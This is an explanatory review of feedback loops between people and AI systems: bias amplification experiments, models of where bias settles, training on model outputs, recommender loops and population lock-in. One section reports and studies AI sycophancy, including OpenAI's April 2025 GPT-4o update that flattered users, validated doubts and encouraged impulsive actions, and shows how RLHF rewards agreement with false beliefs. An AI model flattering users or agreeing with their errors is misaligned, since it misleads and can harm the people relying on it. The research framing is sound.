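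If this explanation is correct, noisier labels should produce more exaggeration. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the same classifier on labels that all leaned about 3 percentage points towards "sad" but differed in accuracy. The classifier also leaned 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it leaned 15 points when they were people's answers, which were right 63% of the time. With random labels, it leaned 50 points, meaning it called every array sad.

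A designer can therefore reduce the exaggeration by collecting more consistent labels, even if they still have a small bias. Showing probabilities instead of verdicts should also help. A well-calibrated model would report a 60% chance of "sad" for each ambiguous array in the example, and its average over the whole set would be 53%, the same as people's.

### Human partners and false labels

To test whether people would pass on the bias in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the AI with 50 people, who saw 100 of the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Other participants then worked with their answers, and two further groups received false information about whether their partner was a person or an AI.

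| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points | 11% |

The last row doesn't prove that people resist bias from other people. The human partners were less biased than the AI, so participants had less bias to pick up from them. Participants took on about 41% of the AI's bias, and the same share of the human partners' bias would have been a rise of about 2 points. The confidence interval for the human partners runs from −1 to 3 points, so the experiment can't rule out a rise of that size.

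Both the actual source of the answers and whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or from people contributed to the lasting bias, but the label had a much larger effect than the source on whether people changed an answer on the spot. People who believed they were working with an AI changed their answers about equally often whether the advice came from an AI or from people, but the AI's advice left them with more than twice as much bias. The rate at which users accept advice is therefore, on its own, a poor estimate of how much bias they are learning.

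### An accurate machine improves judgement

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three fixed-rule algorithms, one after another. One was always right, one overstated the figure by 25 percentage points on average, and one was noisy but unbiased. People again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

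With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with this algorithm for five blocks, and their bias averaged 5 points and grew over time. The loop can also spread accuracy. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up.

In Glickman and Sharot's study, people said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. Asking users whether a system has biased them is therefore not a reliable check.

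The experiment on social judgement used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men, though only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Fifty participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the generated images for 1.5 seconds at a time, and then chose again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. Among 50 others who looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. A repeat of the experiment with slight changes gave the same result. The researchers had generated the images beforehand, so this AI didn't learn from participants either.

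### Where the loop would settle

Since nobody retrained the AI in these experiments, a small model has to stand in for the later passes. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Let e be the lean that people have without AI. People who work with an AI put weight w on its lean and 1 − w on their own, and the AI learns g times the lean in people's judgements:

people's lean = w × AI's lean + (1 − w) × e

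AI's lean = g × people's lean

Substituting the second line into the first gives the point where both stop changing:

people's lean = e(1 − w) / (1 − wg)

| | g = 0 (unbiased AI) | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | 0.80e | 0.89e | e | 1.05e |
| w = 0.5 | 0.50e | 0.67e | e | 1.25e |
| w = 0.8 | 0.20e | 0.33e | e | 5e |

An AI that copies people's lean exactly leaves it unchanged, however much they rely on it. But if the AI exaggerates the lean by 20% (g = 1.2), raising people's reliance on it (w) from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the final lean from 1.25 to 5 times their original lean, e. Once wg reaches 1, which happens here at about w = 0.83, the lean grows without limit, though in practice it would stop growing when every answer was the same.

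The left side of the table describes AI that reduces human bias. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) uses the term "compound human-AI bias" for both cases, because human and AI biases can weaken or strengthen each other. The paper cites a study of a disease-screening tool in which unbiased advice helped users account for how common each disease was.

An AI can also introduce its own bias, for example from unbalanced training data. If this bias is a, it adds wa / (1 − wg) to people's final bias. With w = 0.5 and g = 1.2, people who started with no bias would end up with a bias of 1.25a.

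The face experiment suggests much larger values than the table uses. The AI's lean was about five times that of the people who trained it (g = 5), and by the last block the new participants had taken on about 75% of the AI's lean (w = 0.75). That makes wg 3.75, far beyond the point at which the loop runs away. But g would fall to about 1 with accurate labels, and w was much lower in other tasks. People took on about 8% of the biased algorithm's lean in the short dot experiment and 20% in the longer one. The generated images moved people's choices about 11% of the way to the images' share of white men.

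*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related model in which an AI edits the posts that people exchange. People repeatedly average their original opinion with the edited opinions of others. Suppose everyone gives their original opinion a weight of 0.3, and each edit moves an opinion 10% of the way to a point the AI favours. In a network where influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts 1.9 times as far as a single round of editing would move it. In simulations on part of Twitter's real network, it shifted up to 8.9 times as far as a single round would move it. The AI in this model never learns, so the effect of a fixed bias can grow simply because people keep passing it on.

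### Why speed changes the timing but not the end point

Learning speeds don't appear in the formula for the final lean. To see why, let h be people's step size and m the machine's:

change in people's lean = h × (w × AI's lean + (1 − w)e − people's lean)

change in AI's lean = m × (g × people's lean − AI's lean)

Whatever the values of h and m, the pair stops changing only when both brackets are zero, which gives the same two equations as before. Step sizes between 0 and 1 also don't affect whether the lean grows without limit, which depends only on wg.

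Learning speed determines how long the process takes, and the slower learner limits the pace. When one side learns much faster, the half-life of the whole loop is roughly the slower side's half-life divided by 1 − wg. Suppose people's half-life is 100 days, g is 1.2 and the machine adapts almost at once. With w = 0.5, the loop's half-life is 250 days. With w = 0.8, it is 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. If the machine also had a half-life of 100 days, the latter figure would rise to about 4,950 days, so an extremely fast machine only halves the time.

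When a feedback loop is slow, an auditor can underestimate how large the bias will become. With the fast machine and w = 0.8, people's bias would have grown by about 40% after a year but would eventually reach five times its original size.

Speed can affect the end point if people also learn from outcomes. Suppose outcomes pull people's lean towards zero while the AI pulls it the other way, and let c be the speed of this self-correction divided by the speed at which people adjust to the AI. The final lean becomes

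e(1 − w) / (1 − wg + c)

With w = 0.8 and g = 1.2, self-correction at a tenth of the speed (c = 0.1) lowers the final lean from 5e to 1.4e, and self-correction at equal speed (c = 1) lowers it to 0.19e. How fast people learn from outcomes therefore strongly affects the final lean, but the machine's speed still has no effect on it.

The machine's speed matters in this model only with a further assumption, such as people adjusting to each new version only once, soon after its release. Suppose people then move halfway to the new version's lean (w = 0.5, g = 1.2), which raises their own lean by 10%, and outcomes halve their lean every 100 days until the next release. Their lean then grows by about 5% per release if releases are weekly and shrinks by about 11% if they are monthly. The break-even interval is about 14 days. This is the kind of mismatch Bryant has in mind, but the face experiment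 doesn't support the assumption behind it, because people kept absorbing the same version's bias over 300 arrays.

A machine that never retrains can also preserve errors that people have stopped making. In the face experiment, the first group answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first quarter of the task and 51.9% after that. More than half of the bias in the training data therefore came from the first 25 arrays each person judged. Leaving out these early answers would have removed much of the bias before training.

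### Advice that goes against a stereotype

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can weaken stereotypes as well as spread them. In four experiments, 782 people saw photographs of strangers and picked character traits that fitted their first impressions. Working alone, participants tended to choose traits associated with the stranger's gender. They then judged new faces with advice that they believed came from an AI.

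The advice either followed gender stereotypes or reversed them. In two experiments, it consisted of highlighted traits without explanation. In the other two, it was a short character description written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. Allan and colleagues calculated how much of the advice's bias appeared in people's choices.

| Form of advice | Stereotypical advice | Counter-stereotypical advice |
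|---|---|---|
| Highlighted traits | 37% | 21% |
| Highlighted traits, repeated with more people | 46% | 29% |
| Description that had to use the given traits word for word | 51% | 45% |
| Description with freer wording | 51% | 40% |

Stereotypical advice increased people's bias in all four experiments, and counter-stereotypical advice reversed it. The reversal was weaker than the increase, although the difference was no longer statistically significant with written descriptions.

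These percentages don't prove that people gave counter-stereotypical advice less weight. Suppose someone leans 10 points towards a stereotype and receives advice that leans 100 points towards or against it. If they always give the advice a weight of 0.4, they end up at 46 after stereotypical advice and −34 after counter-stereotypical advice. By Allan and colleagues' measure, the shares would be 46% and 34%, because the person's own lean adds to one and subtracts from the other. Judgements about men do show signs of real resistance, though. In all four experiments, people accepted stereotypical advice about men more often than counter-stereotypical advice, but the kind of advice made no difference to how often they accepted it about women.

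Neutral advice eliminated people's measurable bias when the descriptions had to use the neutral traits word for word, but not when GPT-3.5 could choose its own wording. Designers who try to remove a stereotype from a system's advice should therefore test how users respond to the exact text they will see.

The researchers prepared all the advice in advance, so the AI did not learn, and the study did not vary learning speed. The advice also stayed on screen while people chose. Unlike the face experiment, the study therefore measures immediate influence, not what people had learned.

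*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examined how biased AI recommendations affect hiring decisions. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without recommendations but mirrored the AI's bias with them. Even when the bias was severe, they followed the AI about 90% of the time. In the small model, people who rely this heavily on an AI (w = 0.9) can become biased even if they have no lean of their own (e = 0). If the AI reproduces their lean exactly but adds a lean a of its own at each retraining, they would end up with a lean of 9a.

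### What remains when the AI is switched off

Bias learned from an AI's advice seems to fade at least partly once the advice stops. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI helped with the first 60 samples and gave the wrong answer whenever 40% of the cells were dark. The students then classified 25 more samples without it.

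Students who had received no information about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the 40%-dark samples while the AI was giving advice and 19% after it stopped. They misclassified only 3% of the 60%-dark samples after it stopped. The two kinds of sample were equally hard to classify, so the AI's advice had probably left the students somewhat biased. They could see the correct answer in every image, which may have helped them recover. Loan officers who rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid might recover more slowly.

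Among students warned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, the error rate was 13% with the AI and 7% without it. This difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. In a second experiment, a more general warning reduced the bias that people acquired. In a third, people who were warned and used an AI still made more errors than people who had worked without AI. The AI's errors stayed the same throughout, and none of the experiments varied learning speed.

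### Language models and forecasters

Evidence suggests that g can be above 1 for language models too. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* compares how strongly people and models judge character from faces. For judgements of competence, where comparable human data existed, GPT-4o and other models showed more bias than people did. This was also true when the models gave ratings on a nine-point scale, so a forced choice between two answers can't be the only cause of the exaggeration. However, the models were told to rely on their instincts when unsure, which may have increased it.

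*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) goes further and argues that each new model will be more biased than the last, because biased output influences people's decisions, which end up in training data. The small model supports this only in part, because if wg is below 1, each round adds less bias than the one before and the total levels off. To show that the bias compounds indefinitely, researchers would have to measure how much of it people absorb as well as how much models exaggerate it.

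Forecasts on Metaculus provide some evidence against the loop. Spiro compared how human and AI errors varied across categories of questions. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 afterwards. It should have stayed high if forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases. The mix of questions may also have changed, so the drop doesn't show that AI made forecasters less biased.

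Spiro concludes that the models inherited their biases from people, and thinks the main danger is that a model will confirm an error a forecaster would otherwise have corrected. In the small model, this would lower c, the speed of self-correction. Human bias could then last longer or grow even if the AI did not exaggerate it.

### Measuring the loop in a working system

A bank can estimate w and g with pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's district, provided that district is unrelated to repayment. The lean is the difference in rejection rates between the two districts. Suppose it is 8 percentage points for officers who have never used the model, 12 for a model trained on their decisions, and 10 for officers who have worked with that model for several months.

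The model amplifies the officers' lean from 8 points to 12, so g = 12/8 = 1.5. The officers who use it have moved halfway from 8 to 12, so w = 0.5 and their lean has risen by a quarter so far. If the bank keeps retraining on its officers' decisions and these values hold, the lean will settle at 8 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.75) = 16 points, double its original size.

This forecast is very sensitive to measurement error. If the officers who use the model lean by 10.4 points instead of 10, w is 0.6 and the lean will settle at 32 points. The bank should report a range and repeat the measurement after each retraining. It should also choose at random which officers get the model first, since those who volunteer may already differ from the rest.

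The bank has to measure w on the same kind of decision it uses for retraining. If it retrains on final decisions, which officers make after seeing the model's advice, a test of their unaided judgement will probably underestimate w. Participants in the face experiment changed their answer in a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, so their final answers were closer to the AI's than their first answers were.

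## Bias that passes through many users and back into training data

A bank can measure the bias of its own loan officers. A public chatbot or photo service has millions of users, each changing slowly and separately. Its developer retrains one model on what they all write, click and rate, and each update reaches everyone at about the same time.

Learning from many users averages out their random errors but keeps the errors they share. Suppose 10,000 users each misjudge something by about 10 percentage points in random directions, and all of them also have a bias of 1 point in the same direction. In their average, the random errors shrink to about 0.1 points, while the shared bias stays at 1 point. With more users, the model therefore learns their shared errors more precisely.

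Each feedback channel adds its own distortion. Online posts include text and labels that earlier models produced. Clicks cover only the items the system showed. Ratings record what someone thought of a reply at the time, often before they could find out whether it was right.

### Training on what earlier models produced

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) examines what happens when a model's outputs end up in its successor's training data. In its main example, developers train an image-tagging model on photos from the internet. Some users then let the model tag their new photos, while others tag theirs by hand. The developers later retrain on the old photos and all the new ones. Taori and Hashimoto measure how far one statistic, such as the share of people whom the model tags as female, drifts from its value in the human labels.

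Suppose a dataset contains photos of health workers whom nobody could identify as doctors or nurses by sight, and two-thirds of the labels say "nurse". A model trained on it would be most accurate if it answered "nurse" every time, for the same reason that Glickman and Sharot's classifier answered "sad" too often. If the model did this for an equal number of new photos and they were added to the dataset, the share of "nurse" labels would rise from 67% to 83%. A model that answered "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would be less accurate, but the share would stay at 67%.

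The drift has a ceiling if each model's statistic differs from that of its own training data by at most some amount δ. Let s be the share of new examples that people label. In the long run, the training data carry a fraction 1 − s of the model's drift, and the next model adds at most δ:

drift = (1 − s) × drift + δ

Solving this gives a maximum drift of δ/s. The drift is therefore at most 2δ if people label half of the new examples, and 5δ if they label a fifth. A model whose outputs resemble random samples from its training data has a small δ, so its drift stays small however many times developers retrain it.

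The experiments mostly fit this account. The first two rows of the table cover activities whose photos mostly show women, and the last two cover a small language model that completes sentences.

| Task | Statistic | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, model labels 80% of new ones | Tagged as female | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Photos, model labels 50% of new ones | Tagged as female | 70% | 90% | 95% |
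| Text, model searches for the likeliest wording | Quotation marks per text | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Text, model picks words partly at random | Quotation marks per text | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first photo model was already 20 points off. Even 2δ would take the share past 100%, so the formula sets no useful limit. In a simpler task where half the images showed dogs, the share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 points over about 90 rounds with 80% machine labels. Accuracy meanwhile improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the drift.

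The dog classifier always gave its top answer, yet it behaved much like a random sampler. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to a known property of models that fit their training data almost perfectly: their answers on images they can't distinguish tend to follow the mix of labels they learned. They used this property to stabilise the language model by training it five times as long. The last model then produced 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7, but its writing was less coherent and it copied more of its training data.

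The main experiments varied the share of machine labels and the way the model chose its outputs, but not how often developers retrained. The people in this setting don't learn, because their labels always follow the same pattern.

### Later work adds choosy users and changing tastes

Variety can shrink while the average stays the same. If one text in 1,000 concerns a rare subject, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none about it, and a model trained only on such a sample cannot learn about the subject. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, repeatedly retrained language models on their own output. The output stayed correct but became less diverse, and adding fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it.

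Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender bias in the same kind of loop. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, then on biographies it had written itself, for five rounds. They tested how much better the model recognised the professions of one gender than of the other. When the model completed the openings of real biographies, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the first round, so the bias grew before the model's knowledge declined.

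The later rounds are harder to interpret. The knowledge score eventually fell from 42% to 32%. In a second version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score fell to 25%, and the gender gap rose to 18.8 before dropping to 13.5. By then, the model was also worse at recognising professions overall. Proskurina and colleagues report that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, improved throughout. But they measured it on each round's training data, so the improvement may only reflect the model's own writing becoming more predictable. The study had no users and did not vary learning speed.

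Real users choose which outputs to share, and their tastes may shift with what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulate both effects in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users pick their favourites from the model's outputs, and the model retrains on these picks. The users' taste then moves a fraction β of the way toward the new model's average output, so β is their step size.

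When the model retrained only on the images users picked, it came to produce almost nothing but one kind of image. Users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who preferred cats pushed the model toward cats. When real photos, with equal numbers of each kind, made up 90% of the training data, the model's output stayed varied whatever the users' initial preference.

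Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to a single outcome from any starting point, but the condition in their proof is extremely conservative. At the selection strength used in the main experiments, picked outputs must make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The evidence that 10% is safe therefore comes from the simulations.

This is one of the few studies of population loops that varied how fast people change. The model concentrated on aeroplanes fastest at β = 0.01, where taste has a half-life of 69 rounds, and more slowly at β = 0.3, where the half-life is about two rounds. Users who adapt quickly come to like the varied images they see, so their early picks push the model less strongly in one direction. In the slow case, taste barely changed over the 20 rounds, so retraining on people's choices was enough on its own to remove the variety.

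The formulas also imply that learning speed can determine where the loop ends. The small model of the bank had a single resting point, so speed affected only the timing, but this loop has several. Suppose users want only A, the model produces 10% A and 90% B, and users favour what they want by at most 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.01, the model learns to produce A before the users' taste moves much, and A takes over, whereas at β = 0.3 the users come to like B first, and B takes over. Wei and colleagues did not run this case, but it gives designers a reason to measure how fast people learn as well as how fast the machine does.

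### Clicks on what the system chose to show

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products people see, have had this kind of loop for years. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how users' reactions to the system's choices become new training data, so that small distortions compound. If a site shows one of two equally good articles nine times as often as the other, that article will get about nine times as many clicks. Dividing clicks by showings corrects this, but the site can't calculate a click rate for an article it never shows. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that this missing data also affects testing. If the test data also come from recommended items, the system's errors about items it never shows won't lower its score.

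It is less clear whether such loops narrow people's views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) cites randomised trials in which recommenders entrenched users' opinions and studies that found the opposite, and it lists one 2024 study on both sides. Systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion. This disagreement is about whether the effect exists, and it doesn't establish what role learning speed plays.

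AI agents that browse and buy for people could further weaken the channel through which users' own preferences reach training data. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives a theoretical result in which the long-run variety of recommendations depends on the share of signals that come from users' own preferences rather than from their agents. That share plays much the same role as the share of human labels in Taori and Hashimoto's formula.

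### Ratings that reward agreement

Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' replies. They commonly train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. This can make the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them when it should correct them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias among raters can become a large one in the chatbot. In a simplified version, every reply that agrees with a user's false belief earns the same reward, as does every reply that corrects it. Training then changes the odds that the chatbot agrees:

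new odds = old odds × (odds that raters prefer agreement)ᵇ

The number b measures how strongly training favours reward. Suppose the chatbot initially agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time and raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time. After training, the chatbot agrees 23% of the time with b = 1 and 65% with b = 10. If raters instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, training with b = 10 would cut agreement to 3%. Stronger training amplifies the raters' preference, but the effect is small if the chatbot almost never agreed to begin with. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop training from making agreement more common. They did not study repeated updates or raters who learn.

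OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update over 24 and 25 April that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

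The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the user data was positive. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

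A user can rate a reply highly within seconds, but if the reply encourages a bad decision, the harm may take weeks to appear, and the user is unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. One way to measure it is to ask a random sample of users to reread their rated conversations a month later and rate the advice again. If ratings of agreeable replies fall more than ratings of other replies, the quick ratings were misleading.

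The episode is weaker evidence about a loop, because the new version was in general use for only a few days. That left little time for it to change people and for their changed behaviour to reach the next model. OpenAI had combined several changes, so we can't isolate the effect of the ratings from its account, which it calls an early assessment. OpenAI also did not compare faster and slower updates.

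Evidence from 2026 suggests that human ratings play a more limited role. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three public collections of human preferences for signs that people reward agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

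| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. The worrying figure is the 23.4% in Chatbot Arena, where people voted for agreeable replies to moral claims that deserved correction. The raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. Developers therefore can't assume that human feedback has one fixed bias, because it varies with the raters, the topic, and the instructions. Even a gap as small as the 10 points in the 55–45 example above matters if training optimizes strongly for the preferred replies.

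Sycophancy also has sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judge de-emphasised those values. Placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models, without any retraining. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in models that had not yet learned from human ratings, although another researcher could not reproduce it on OpenAI's base models. None of these studies varied learning speed.

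### How a population could lock in a false belief

Qiu and colleagues propose that feedback loops between people and language models will lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change. They call this the lock-in hypothesis and support it with a mathematical model, simulations and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and receives the AI's estimate, and the AI receives every person's estimate. The people and the AI combine these estimates by Bayes' theorem, giving more weight to more certain ones. The AI multiplies the certainty of each person's estimate by a trust factor λ₁, and each person multiplies the certainty of the AI's estimate by λ₂. A factor of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much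 as one's own.

The trouble comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. A person's measurement enters the AI's estimate, and the person then hears that estimate and treats it as independent support. The added confidence goes back to the AI, and so on. One trip around the loop multiplies recycled certainty by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the group locks in when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both trust factors at 0.2, the product of the three numbers is 4. A trip from the users to the AI and back takes two rounds, so after 20 rounds the group treats its first measurements as if it had made them about a million times. Each person has taken only 20 measurements by then, and new ones no longer make any difference. If the product is 1 or less, the estimates eventually reach the truth. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this threshold in simulations with products of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. They varied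 trust but not learning speed, since everyone updates once per round.

How easily the condition is met depends on how the AI combines people's views. If it adds up everyone's certainty, any trust factors above 0.1 are enough with 100 people. If it averages their views instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition reduces to λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves, however many of them there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows.

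"False" here also means anything other than exactly right. In the example with 100 people, the early errors largely cancel out, and the group would typically settle within a tenth of a single measurement's usual error. The greater danger is that the group becomes too certain to respond if the true value later changes. The model omits fact-checking and AI abilities that don't depend on human opinion, both of which work against lock-in.

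### Simulated believers

For the simulations, Qiu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people consulted the authority and revised their views according to a level of trust the researchers assigned. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

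The mathematical model doesn't predict this last result. People who combine their estimates and trust each one equally should settle near their starting average. Something else must have pushed the simulated people to the extreme, perhaps the language model's bias on the topic or its wording of the summaries. One model played every part, so they would have shared any such bias. They also saw no outside evidence that could have changed their minds. The simulations did not vary how fast anyone learned.

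### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

The third test uses WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a separate website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity is based on the distance between two randomly chosen concepts on the tree. It runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion in the users' messages.

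If models absorb people's ideas and feed them back, diversity should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Diversity should also start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when a newly trained version replaces an old one. Qiu and colleagues tested this by comparing the trend just before and just after three version changes. On their main measure, the trend shifted downward at all three, though for one version the result depended on the measure.

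They then followed the heaviest 1% of users, which helps rule out a change in who was using the site. All six measures of diversity fell with each new version. Two of the declines were statistically significant (P = 0.030 and 0.035), but the decline in the main measure was not (P = 0.07). Neither of the two would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests, although that correction is strict when the measures overlap as much as these do.

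Even a real drop in diversity could have causes other than a feedback loop. The same person might bring different tasks to a new version because it is better at some of them. A version that declined more political questions would narrow the range of topics without changing anyone's opinion. News events around a release could also narrow it, and the site lost access to GPT-4 for four months. Among light users, diversity rose with use. Qiu and colleagues attribute this partly to self-selection, since people who find the model unhelpful tend to leave.

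The diversity measure records which subjects people mention, not what they think about them. Two users who argue for and against the death penalty mention the same concept, so measured diversity would stay the same if one persuaded the other.

Qiu and colleagues say that the data only partially support their hypothesis and that they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They call for randomised trials, such as one using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. A developer could run a more direct test by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model that differ only in whether retraining uses recent conversations. If users' stated opinions converged faster with the version retrained on recent conversations, the loop would be the likely cause. Retraining that version weekly for some users and every few months for others would show whether speed matters. The WildChat data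 can't show this because each version change happened only once and on a single schedule.

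## Choosing when and how the machine should update

A hospital or a bank can often choose its own update schedule and test it, whereas OpenAI released each version of its models once, on a single schedule. The first choice is whether the machine should keep learning during use.

### A fixed machine or an adaptive one

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, prove that under certain assumptions co-adaptation can't beat a well-chosen fixed decoder that a person learns to use. The argument has two steps. Whatever decoder co-adaptation ends with, the person can do no better than to master it completely. And no decoder, however well the person masters it, beats the best one:

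error after co-adaptation ≥ error with the same final decoder, fully mastered ≥ error with the best decoder, fully mastered

A designer who can calculate the best decoder in advance can therefore supply it on the first day and leave the rest of the learning to the person. The first step assumes that people learn as well as possible. To find the best decoder for the second step, the designer must know how noisy each signal is, which errors the person wants to reduce and which signals the person can learn to produce. The proof also describes only where learning ends and doesn't show how long the person will take to get there.

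Merel and colleagues tested their method with four people who moved a cursor along a line. A camera tracked their movements, and software turned these into six noisy artificial brain signals. One decoder was based on people's natural hand movements. The other was calculated in advance and relied on the least noisy signals, so in one version people had to move a hand up and down to send the cursor sideways. People hit targets faster with the calculated decoder in nearly all cases. The experiment shows that people can learn an unnatural decoder, but it did not vary learning speed or compare these fixed decoders with an adaptive one.

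De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion in a simulation. A simulated user produces eight body signals, which the interface turns into a two-dimensional cursor position, so that many movements have no effect on the cursor. The user gradually comes to repeat the movements that affect the cursor most, while the interface shifts towards the directions in which the user moves most. Neither has any information about a target.

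De Santis tried 20 learning rates for the user and 20 for the interface, in all 400 combinations, over the equivalent of about 13 minutes of use. The main score was the angle between the user's two main directions of movement and the two that the interface responds to. The angle averaged 11.5 degrees with an adaptive interface and at least 40 degrees with a fixed one. It was below 1 degree when the user and the interface had the same learning rate. The worst pairs combined a fast interface with a very slow user, or a very fast user with a slow interface. This is one of the few studies to vary both learning rates, though it did so only in simulation.

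| Assumption | Merel and colleagues | De Santis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Small errors in the cursor's position | Movements that affect the cursor |
| What the designer knows | The goal and the noise in each signal | Only how the user moves |
| How the person learns | Finds the best way to use the decoder | Repeats what worked, and can get stuck |
| The fixed machine | The best one possible | One calibrated on a minute of random movement |

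The two results are compatible. De Santis compared the adaptive interface with an unoptimised fixed one that the simulated user never mastered. The user came closer to mastering it when trying independent random movements instead of smooth sequences, so part of the problem was poor exploration. The score also favours adaptation, because an interface that turns towards the user's movements reduces the angle even if the cursor gets no nearer to where a real person wants it.

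A fixed machine is therefore a good choice when designers can find a suitable one in advance, users get enough practice to master it, and conditions stay the same. Adaptation makes more sense when the goal is unknown or users get stuck. People still have to learn with an adaptive machine, since De Santis's simulated users generally changed their movements more with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one. Neither study covers the most common reason for retraining an adviser, a change in the world.

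### How long to wait

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI adviser that rates each arriving patient as urgent or able to wait. A nurse sees the rating and decides. The mix of patients slowly changes, so a version that was good in January makes more mistakes by June. But every new version makes mistakes on some cases where nurses had learned to rely on the old one.

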